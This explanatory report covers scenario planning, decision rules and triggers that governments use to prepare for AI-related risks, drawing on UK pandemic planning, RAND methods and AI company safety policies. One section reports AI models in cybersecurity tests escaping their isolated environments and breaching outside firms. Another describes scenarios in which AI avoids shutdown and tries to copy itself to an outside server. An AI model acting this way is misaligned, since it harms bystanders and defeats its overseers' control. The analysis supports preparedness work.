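Influenza was the most serious civil emergency in the UK's risk assessments from 2005 until COVID-19 arrived. In 2018, officials told the new health secretary that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century, and that a reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

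The assessments did include a scenario for new infectious diseases other than influenza, but officials based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. In the 2019 version, they assumed 200 deaths, compared with 820,000 for influenza. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over a thousand times as many as officials had assumed for that scenario.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that planners also failed to anticipate transmission of the disease by people without symptoms, who don't know that they should stay at home. Planners for influenza assumed that large numbers of people would fall ill, so the government had no testing and contact-tracing system that it could expand quickly. The SARS-type scenario included contact tracing, but only on a small scale.

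Lockdown was closer to an unlisted factor because, according to Hallett, the assessments had not covered the harm that the government's own response could do. In 2022, a government board attributed a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020 partly to lockdown.

Several witnesses told the inquiry that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett disagreed, because SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had already shown the danger. Katharine Hammond, who had run the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, said the unit lacked the capacity to plan for many different pandemics. It instead identified general capabilities that the government could adapt quickly.

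Hammond's defence has some force, since each extra scenario takes time and the list could go on indefinitely. But officials had already planned for an influenza pandemic and a contained outbreak of another disease. Combining the two types of disease with the two scales would have given them four scenarios, including the one they left out, a pandemic of a disease other than influenza.

Hallett also endorsed the Royal Academy of Engineering's advice that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities. This would help with events dismissed as unlikely, but only after someone has described them. It also would not have exposed the false assurance, repeated in the assessments for years, that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

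The government has since added more general pandemic scenarios. Planners who revise a list after a disaster can also overcorrect. Mengesha and colleagues note that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism, and that this skewed the capabilities the agency later recommended.

### Tails, intervals and updating

In an integrated risk assessment, analysts can keep an unlikely event in the model by giving it a small probability, whose size depends on the shape they assume for the distribution. Suppose AI-enabled attacks cost the UK more than £10 billion in one year out of ten. In a thin-tailed model, the chance of exceeding a given loss might fall tenfold with each further £10 billion, while in a heavy-tailed model it might fall only fourfold with each doubling of the loss.

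| Annual loss above | Chance with a thin tail | Chance with a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| £10bn | 10% | 10% |
| £20bn | 1% | 2.5% |
| £40bn | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| £60bn | 0.0001% | 0.3% |

An analyst could hardly tell these models apart using ten years of records, because under either one most decades would contain no loss above £20 billion. Yet their estimates of the probability of a loss above £60 billion, the cost of waiting if take-off occurs, differ nearly 3,000-fold. An analyst who chooses the thin-tailed model has in effect dismissed take-off, perhaps without discussing it with anyone.

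Wider intervals make out-of-range values less common. The US economists' 90% ranges for growth missed in six of 18 years, so in practice they were 67% ranges. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 1.7 times as wide. The same correction would change the cyber official's estimate of the share of losses prevented, from a range of 5–15% to one of 1.5–18.5%. At 1.5%, the $6 billion programme would need annual losses of $400 billion to pay for itself.

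Analysts can also add an allowance for missing scenarios. If two of the last ten serious incidents had not been on any earlier list, analysts might assume that a fifth of future losses will come from outside the model, and raise an £8 billion estimate to £10 billion. This could help a finance ministry decide how much money to hold in reserve. But adding £2 billion to the expected loss under every plan does not change how the plans rank, and nobody can say how well each plan would cope with an event nobody has imagined.

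Regular updating corrects the probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose an analyst gives take-off a 1% chance, then sees a test result that is five times as likely if take-off is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, raises the chance to about 5%. A second independent result of the same strength raises it to 20%, and a third to 56%. The break-even points are about 2.9% and 50%, so the UK government would switch from waiting to the response team after the first result, and to the full programme after the third.

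An analyst who started at a probability of zero would still be at zero after all three results, because the formula multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence. Even a tiny probability is therefore worth keeping in the model. A factor missing from the model has no probability to update, so someone must first notice that the model can't explain what is happening.

### Stress tests and the edge of the model

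RDM analysts don't need to decide how heavy a tail is. They can set wide ranges and let the computer combine values in ways people might not. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) used this approach to test environmental policies over the 21st century. One promising policy failed badly in a future where today's poorer countries had become richer than today's rich ones, by as much as they are now poorer. The researchers doubted that any group of experts would have written such a scenario.

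They also deliberately tested a policy against surprises, an exercise they had described in *Confronting Surprise* (2002). The policy, called Safety Valve, set a target for limiting pollution but relaxed it if the cost exceeded 1% of GDP. The researchers asked RAND experts from several fields to suggest surprises that could make it fail. The experts proposed a technological breakthrough that made growth much cleaner, a global epidemic, and a future generation that lived in a virtual world and did not care about the environment. No existing input represented these surprises, so the researchers had to change the model's structure to add them. The surprises occurred in 2050 in the earlier paper and in 2030 in the book.

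Without surprises, Safety Valve did much worse than the best alternative in 51 of 2,278 futures. When the researchers allowed technological surprises, it did so in 61 of 2,264. To reject the policy in the original test, a decision-maker would have had to think each bad future nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, giving the bad futures a combined probability of a little under 19%. With surprises, five times as likely was enough, or a combined probability of about 12%. The surprises reduced the policy's safety margin, but the policy was still a reasonable choice.

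The result offers limited reassurance because the experts had little time and the researchers made only simple changes to the model. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that with more time or larger changes, the experts could undoubtedly have found surprises that cast doubt on the policy.

RDM can't vary what its model leaves out. The environmental model did not represent education, so researchers could not use it to test education policies or see what would happen if schools failed. Lempert and colleagues also considered a much more detailed model covering 162 countries. In that model, markets keep working throughout the century, so no number of runs could produce a future in which they broke down. An RDM study based on GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, would never produce a future in which criminals steal an AI system, because GATE does not represent the misuse of AI.

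Adaptable plans offer some protection against factors outside the model. The UK's response team could expand or take on a different task, whereas the full programme commits most of its money at the start. But a plan can adapt in the wrong direction if its managers monitor the wrong thing. In Safety Valve's worst future, high costs led governments to relax the pollution target. Pollution then caused repeated epidemics, a harm that the policy's cost limit did not measure.

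### A fourth column

RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. It recommends listing a plan's assumptions and looking for those that could fail. The UK's full programme depends on defensive AI, and the three-column table assumes that this AI works for the defenders.

Suppose attackers secretly take control of the AI system. Waiting would lose £30 billion, because many private companies already use the system. The response team would lose £25 billion. The full programme would lose £70 billion, because it would have given the system access to hospitals, power stations and water companies.

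| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Compromised AI | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 47 |
| Response team | 4 | 7 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 7 |
| Full programme | 12 | 12 | 13 | 70 | 70 | 45 |

With three scenarios, minimax loss selected the full programme, whose largest loss was £13 billion. Adding the fourth scenario raises that loss to £70 billion, so the rule now selects the response team. Minimax regret selected the response team before and still does, because the team's regret in the new scenario is zero. The full programme's regret in that scenario is £45 billion.

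This shows how much the full programme's reputation as the cautious choice depended on an unwritten assumption. It doesn't prove that minimax regret handles surprise better in general, because the team happens to do best in the new column, and a scenario in which small teams fail could have favoured another plan.

Probabilities help an official judge how seriously to take the new column. Suppose the official gives take-off a 60% chance, high enough to favour the full programme in the original table. If the official then adds a chance of compromise and reduces the other probabilities in proportion, the response team becomes the better choice once the chance of compromise exceeds about 3%. The official could ask security engineers whether a 3% chance of compromise is plausible without asking them to forecast AI progress.

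### Models that broke out of their tests

Recent events have made it easier to believe that AI used for security work could itself cause a breach. Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations.

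Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case. In all four, the test instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

None of GO-Science's five scenarios includes an accident like this. In Open Frontier, operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and avoid being shut down. In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server. Neither scenario has a safety test that harms a bystander. A closer match appears in GO-Science's separate list of shocks that departments can use to test their policies. In that example, officials expect agreed checks on AI systems to work, but the checks miss a danger because nobody can evaluate general intelligence across every use. This still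 differs from the 2026 accident, in which the checks themselves created the danger. Another published scenario set may contain a better match, but a department relying on the UK's would not have found one.

The breaches also began before GO-Science published its scenarios in June. The earliest known case dates from January, and others go back to April. The companies had the evidence in their own records but had not noticed it. Anthropic's first search missed the January case. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

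Planners knew that AI could hack and that engineers sometimes misconfigure networks. They were less likely to consider the two together, as happened in these accidents, because most models of cyber risk start with an attacker. SaferAI's list of attackers runs from amateurs to state agencies but doesn't include a laboratory that attacks someone by mistake. An RDM model using the same list would have had the same gap, however many times it was run.

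### Has AI already passed the UK's lowest level?

GO-Science stated the lowest level on its capability scale that it considered plausible for 2030, so readers can check whether actual AI capability falls below that level. At that level, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs" or learn continuously once in use.

Less than three months after GO-Science published the scale, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize question about fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the computer-checked proof, which shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written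 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

Two more results followed on 2 December. Google DeepMind's agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). An Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the model found the argument, and researchers and proof-checking software then confirmed it.

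Whether AI made these breakthroughs on its own depends on how much of the work it must do itself. A strict standard would require a system to choose the question, find the method and judge whether the answer matters. None of these results clearly meets that standard, since mathematicians had posed all four questions long before. Radar Digital reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano also guided DeepMind's agents. Live Science reports a dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

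The invariant subspace result meets a looser standard, which requires only that the system find the decisive argument once someone has given it the question. This standard is also closer to GO-Science's usage, because AI at the middle capability level works autonomously within a general direction set by people. GO-Science lists mathematics among the fields in which AI far outperforms experts at the middle level, but not at the lowest. AI therefore appears to have passed the lowest level for 2030 in mathematics before the end of 2026.

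Scores also rose sharply during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test outside mathematics in which an AI system has to work out, without instructions, how unfamiliar, game-like environments operate. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that leading models scored under 1%, while humans could solve every environment. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, so part of the higher score depended on the set-up.

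These scores suggest that the best models can now work out an unfamiliar task while doing it. They don't show that a model retains what it learns and improves from month to month, the continuous learning that GO-Science's lowest level excludes. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because software can check the answers. GO-Science warns that gains there may not carry over to work such as designing experiments, where feedback is slower and less certain.

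A department can therefore keep using the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but should first raise the level of mathematical ability they assume AI will have. Their assumptions about laboratory science, jobs and public attitudes could still hold. If the department's plan depends on a mathematical problem staying hard to solve, as some encryption does, the department should raise that level before running the test.

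### Can abilities appear without warning?

Planners could adjust their ranges in time if AI improved steadily. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) reports that a language model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but that particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered less than 1% of three-digit addition problems correctly. A version with 13 billion parameters answered 8% correctly, and one with 175 billion answered 80%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects many more examples.

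*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most apparent jumps in language models' abilities come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get all five digits of an answer right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. When the scoring gave partial credit, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

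In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) defended a narrower version of the original finding. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their overall error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The evidence therefore supports some real thresholds, but fewer than the early examples suggested.

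The harm from an ability may rise suddenly even when the ability improves smoothly. A five-step cyberattack is like the five-digit answer, since the attacker usually gains little from completing only four steps. Testers who score each step separately would see improvement earlier than those who record only completed attacks, who would see almost none until the danger was close. Scoring steps separately would not give early warning for any step with a threshold of the kind Du and colleagues describe, because the score for that step would stay at chance until shortly before the model mastered it.

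## How do scenarios become preparations and triggers for action?

Officials cannot foresee every way AI could help someone disable a hospital, but most such attacks call for a similar response. Somebody has to spot the attack, warn other hospitals, keep patients alive while the computers are down and restore the systems. In capability-based planning, officials ask what the government would need to do in each scenario and prepare first for the needs that recur across scenarios. "Capability" here means something the state can do, such as shutting down a data centre, rather than something an AI system can do.

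Suppose the UK government considers three capabilities in four futures, including the one in which attackers secretly control its defensive AI.

| Government capability | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Compromised AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn every hospital of an attack within an hour | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Run hospitals for a week without networks | | Needed | Needed | Needed |
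| Cut off an AI system in commercial data centres | | | Needed | Needed |

The warning system is a safe purchase because it is needed in every future. The power to cut off an AI system is needed in only two, but those two have the largest losses, and a law granting that power might cost little. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing capabilities that are useful across many futures, as well as those that protect against the worst futures at low cost.

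### Fifteen American scenarios

The United States applied this method nationally after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Homeland Security Council wrote the 15 National Planning Scenarios: 12 terrorist attacks, an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. According to a July 2005 account by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the Department of Homeland Security then listed more than 1,600 tasks that the scenarios would require and picked out about 300 as critical. It used these to derive 36 capabilities for police, fire, health and other services.

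Officials had reasons for emphasizing terrorism. They told the auditors they had left out events for which the country already had well-tested responses, including floods, its most frequent natural disaster. They also had decades of data on natural disasters and very little on terrorism. Bea's briefing for Congress, *The National Preparedness System* (2005), cites the department's explanation that attacks with weapons of mass destruction posed the gravest threat and generally required the capabilities the country most lacked.

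Planning for gaps makes sense, but someone also has to check that the other responses work. The funding rules discouraged such checks, because exercises funded by certain federal grants in 2005 had to be about terrorism. Bea's summary of the hurricane scenario also looks careless. It describes a category 5 storm hitting a major city and a million people evacuating, but gives the economic impact as only "millions of dollars", compared with hundreds of billions for the earthquake.

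Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast the month after the audit. According to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), President Bush had ordered the department in 2003 to help local services prepare for all hazards, but officials did not agree until 2005, after those services complained, to shift their focus away from preventing terrorism. Nextgov expected people to argue for years about how much the department's policies had helped or hindered the response.

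The scenarios may have skewed the list of capabilities less than Mengesha and colleagues suggest, since by GAO's count 30 of the 36 applied to every kind of emergency. A fire service, for example, needs much the same equipment after a bombing as after a gas explosion. The scenarios could distort the order of priorities more. A capability useful only against terrorists would apply to 12 of the 15 scenarios, or 80%, while one useful only in natural disasters would apply to three, or 20%. If planners gave the two types of emergency equal weight, each capability would score 50%. GAO also complained that nobody had ranked the scenarios by risk, so it was unclear how the department would decide which gaps to fill first.

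### The Arcadia Impact pilot

Mengesha and colleagues tried to make such choices visible in an August 2026 pilot study for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. They chose four classes of threat and, for each, three yes-or-no questions on which the scenarios had to differ.

| Threat class | Questions that separate the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
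| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? Does AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Do only a few actors have the AI? |
| AI and cyberattack | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have the AI? Does AI act without human approval? |

Three questions give eight combinations of answers, so four classes could produce 32 scenarios. The study uses 28, although one of its charts covers 29. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team kept the most severe one.

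The team then listed 65 government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. It had time to rate only 13 of them, with at most two raters for each. The raters began with three yes-or-no tests, which the study calls gates:

- Applicable: the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- Deployable: a competent government could improvise it in time, without special preparation.
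- Necessary: nothing else could realistically take its place.

They also scored effectiveness and externalities from 1 to 3. Externalities are the negative side effects of the government's own action, and a score of 3 includes harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk. Shutting down a group of data centres, for example, might stop a runaway AI system but also cut off hospitals that depend on them, and separate scores record both effects. Each scenario also had a severity level: national, global catastrophe or existential.

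A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The team tried five and ranked the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each passed.

| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly without severe externalities |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis without severe externalities |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
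| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | passes the load-bearing rule in an existential scenario |

The team uses "no-regret" loosely, because the rule doesn't compare a capability with the best alternative in each future.

Coordination, meaning mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most rules, so a government could start there before deciding how cautious to be. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist, neither of which would cost much.

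Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions passed in just one in 28 scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use came first, passing in nine in 28. The agreement among the other rules is also less impressive than it looks, because they overlap. Anything that passes do-no-harm also passes no-regret, and anything that passes worst-case also passes load-bearing.

The results for loss of control are more worrying. Some scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently had a 95% chance of working, all 12 would work only 54% of the time. A government that had paid for 11 might still have no effective response. Biological scenarios required far fewer capabilities, and existing institutions could handle more of the work. The raters judged that a capability was needed but could not be improvised in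 62% of cases for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattack.

One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capability. Either the list of capabilities is incomplete, or an emergency response is the wrong way to deal with a country that comes to dominate through AI.

Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative. The researchers did the rating themselves, and one person rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would face 1,820 pairs and up to 9,100 judgements. The team tried using language models as raters, but thinks researchers must first check them against experts. Because every scenario counts equally, the mix of scenarios determines how much weight each kind of future gets, as it did in the American case. Every scenario fits at least two of GO-Science's five futures for 2030, but only about 14%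 fit Slow Burn, so an official who expects slow progress would want a different mix. The ratings also show only what governments would need, not what any government has. The method has no triggers either, so a government could use it to decide that it should acquire the power to contain an AI system, but not to decide when.

### From a list to a pathway

Dutch water planners have worked on timing for longer. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) gives every action a "sell-by date", the point at which it no longer meets its objective. The date depends on how the future unfolds, and a rough estimate is enough. Planners then draw a chart like a metro map, where each line is an action and each station is a chance to switch to another. In the paper's example, one action fails after about five years and another lasts a century in every scenario but one. The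 short-lived action may still be a good start if it is cheap and leaves the other actions available.

Planners watch signposts, which are indicators such as sea level, to know when to switch to a different course of action. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which an agreed action starts. That action might reinforce the plan, correct it or take advantage of good news. If the plan's main assumptions have failed, the trigger should start a full reassessment.

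A trigger set at the point of failure comes too late, because the next action takes time to prepare. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate*, therefore count back from the expected failure to the last moment when a decision would still be in time. They also distinguish signposts close to the cause of a problem from signposts that measure how well the plan is working. For example, sea level gives earlier warning than flood damage, but flood damage is more likely to convince a minister to act.

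The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood defences and freshwater supply, appointed ten experts to watch for such signals. They follow global average sea level as well as the level at the Dutch coast, because the global figure should reveal a trend sooner. They also count storm-surge alarms as well as barrier closures, because alarms are more frequent. When early signs suggested that the sea might rise faster than assumed, the programme commissioned research but did not bring forward any construction, which would have been more expensive and so needed stronger evidence.

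### A pathway for the response team

The UK's response team is a natural first action because it had the lowest worst-case regret of the three plans in the loss table. The pathway could run as follows.

In 2027, the government sets up the team, passes the emergency law and negotiates the contracts that a full programme would need. Officials use tests that developers have never seen to track the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. They also record the share of serious attacks on essential services that the team contains within a day.

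The team begins to grow into the full programme if the task length reaches its trigger. It also does so if it contains fewer than 80% of attacks for two quarters in a row, even if the task length stays below its trigger. If investigators find that attackers have taken over a defensive AI system, the government stops the expansion and reassesses, because the full programme does worst in that future. If neither measure has moved much after three years, the team shrinks.

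The trigger for task length depends on how fast AI improves and how long the expansion takes. Suppose the team can no longer cope once AI reliably completes a month-long project, or about 160 working hours. If task length doubles at a steady rate, the trigger should be:

trigger = 160 hours ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Two years to expand | One year | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
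| 12 months | 40 hours | 80 hours | 113 hours |
| 8 months | 20 hours | 57 hours | 95 hours |
| 4 months | 2.5 hours | 20 hours | 57 hours |

METR had already measured 3.1 hours at this level of reliability in the spring of 2026. If that figure doubles every four months and expanding the team takes two years, the trigger would have passed before the team existed. If the government could expand the team in six months, it could wait until the measured figure reached 57 hours. Passing the law and negotiating the contracts early may therefore help more than a better forecast of AI progress.

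An early trigger also risks a false alarm, which costs £5 billion to £8 billion in the loss table, about as much as a take-off would if the government had only the team in place. These figures assume that the government keeps one plan throughout, and a switch halfway would need its own estimate. If a quarterly test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in two years is 57%. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts that to about 6% but delays the response by three months, during which task length would grow by 68% if it doubled every four months.

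### Two triggers from RAND

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues proposed that any plan that assumes slow progress be reviewed once AI either completes multiweek software projects on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

The software trigger has probably not fired, though it may be close. Two working weeks are 80 hours. If METR's February estimate of 12 hours at a 50% success rate has doubled every four months, it is now about 68 hours. At the same rate, the spring estimate for 80% reliability would now be only about 10 hours. The answer therefore depends on how reliable the AI has to be, which the trigger doesn't specify. Nor does it specify whether a large team of AI agents counts as one system, so officials might disagree about whether a software project on the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, which used thousands of agents, would meet it.

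The research trigger is harder to check because nobody publishes the share of AI research that is automated, but the speed of progress gives a rough idea. If automated work took no time and the remaining work took as long as before, automating a share *s* of research would speed it up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI at Anthropic would then mean that 41% was automated. METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, would mean that between 23% and 67% was automated if AI were responsible for all of the speed-up, and the trigger lies within that range.

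Even this sum could be misleading, because AI might write nearly all of a company's code while researchers still wait days for experiments to finish. Most tasks would then be automated, but progress would hardly be faster. The trigger may already have fired at some laboratories if it is measured by counting tasks. The companies can best measure this, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to publish such figures unless their rivals do the same.

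Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off automatic responses. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. This warning is in tension with their call for concrete triggers, but the two are compatible if the triggered action is modest. Reviewing a plan takes little effort, so a vague threshold for doing so does little harm. A trigger that stops a company's training run or releases billions of pounds needs a much more exact definition.

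Indicators can also stop measuring what planners care about. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models all score too close to the top to compare. Test questions also leak into training data, and developers tune their models to score well. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping questions hidden, changing tests every month and using several indicators at once. A score is likely to be too high if the developer uses it to advertise the model, and too low if a high score would force the developer to delay a release.

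Different policies also need different signposts. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests before release, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Governments can wait for evidence of job losses before helping displaced workers, but benefits and retraining schemes take years to legislate and set up, so governments have to build them before the trigger.

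### Promises by AI companies

The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are triggers too. Each is part of an if-then commitment, a promise to add safeguards or stop if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. The commitment doesn't require a forecast, because it applies whenever the ability appears. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the main versions as they stood before Anthropic's revision in February. Anthropic had AI Safety Levels, OpenAI had High and Critical risk levels, and Google DeepMind had Critical Capability Levels. The policies named who would decide and included firm promises to halt or withhold a model that lacked the required safeguards.

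Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge to pause and moved from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

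Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Mengesha and colleagues say that any slowdown now depends on whether rivals take measures that others can verify. This partly extended an older idea, because Anthropic had already said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

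The company has a point that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the world may face the same danger a few months later, with the careful developer further behind. But a trigger is useful to other people only if they can rely on the action that follows. A government that had planned on a pause at Anthropic would have had to change its plans in February. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The risk reports give outsiders an argument to examine, as METR has done, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop if outsiders find the argument unsound.

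### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

Outside reviewers can struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, even with good access. METR, for example, could say only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Thresholds also vary between companies, and Mengesha and colleagues see no reliable way for outsiders to confirm that a model has passed one. This is a serious problem for a promise that depends on what rivals do.

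Doubt about where a threshold lies can also weaken cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avert a climate disaster. When they were unsure how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. To see a possible reason, suppose ten companies have each promised 10 units of safety spending, and disaster follows if the total is below 100, so any company that breaks its promise causes the disaster. If the required total is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, one broken promise raises the chance of disaster by only ten percentage points. Each company then has less reason to pay and less reason to expect the others to.

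Mengesha proposes a public register to reduce this doubt. A public authority would publish a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. They would not have to agree on a single threshold, because each could see how the others intended to respond. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests similar rules for public bodies, under which certain incidents would automatically trigger stricter access controls or suspension. Neither proposal has been tried in practice.

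Some triggers already have legal force. California has required AI companies to report serious incidents since January 2026. Similar duties under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August, and New York's begin in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these laws assume the authority receiving a report can identify who or what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage. In their pilot, 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated generally needed preparation before the crisis began.

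## Does scenario planning lead to better decisions?

Writing scenarios and agreeing triggers takes time that officials could use elsewhere, so it matters whether the work improves their decisions. Supporters make three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that scenarios can widen what people consider. For example, the US cyber official might read GO-Science's Open Frontier and think for the first time about a future in which defences stop very little crime. The second is that scenarios can change what people choose, as they would if the official then bought a smaller programme that can expand. The third is that the new choice can turn out better than the old one would have. Researchers can test for changes in thinking and choice in a day. Results are much harder to test, because only one future happens and no one can observe how the rejected programme would have done.

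### Do people think more widely?

Researchers often use confidence to measure whether scenario planning improves decisions, since someone who takes several futures seriously should be less sure of any one forecast. Early results conflicted. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that MBA students gave wider ranges for figures such as market share after working with scenarios, but his study had no control group. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek included a control group and found that psychology students became more confident in long-range forecasts, including one of Chicago's murder rate, after reading scenarios.

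Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed both studies in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, then tested experts instead of students. They ran one-day workshops at three US transport agencies, where freight executives, government planners and others judged which roads, ports and railways deserved investment over the next 30 years. The experts gave their judgments before seeing any scenario and again after discussing several. At a seaport, about 70% of 285 judgments changed, but average confidence was 81% both times. At a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgments changed, again with no significant shift in average confidence. Individual experts did become more or less sure about particular projects.

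In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that described the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the available strategies in much the same way. The evidence that scenarios lead people to explore more widely is therefore weaker than the method's reputation suggests.

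### Do people choose differently?

In the fishery experiment, both groups explored in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios chose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainty significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. Columbia Climate School's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, which describes the project behind the experiment, treats finding the successful adaptive strategy as the "right" decision. But someone who trusts a forecast could reasonably choose the strategy that does best in the most likely future. The result is good evidence that scenarios make people favour robust plans, but it is evidence of better decisions only where robustness is worth a worse result in that future.

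The freight experts moved in a similar direction. In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside and decide later. Between the start and end of the workshop, the share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while support for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%.

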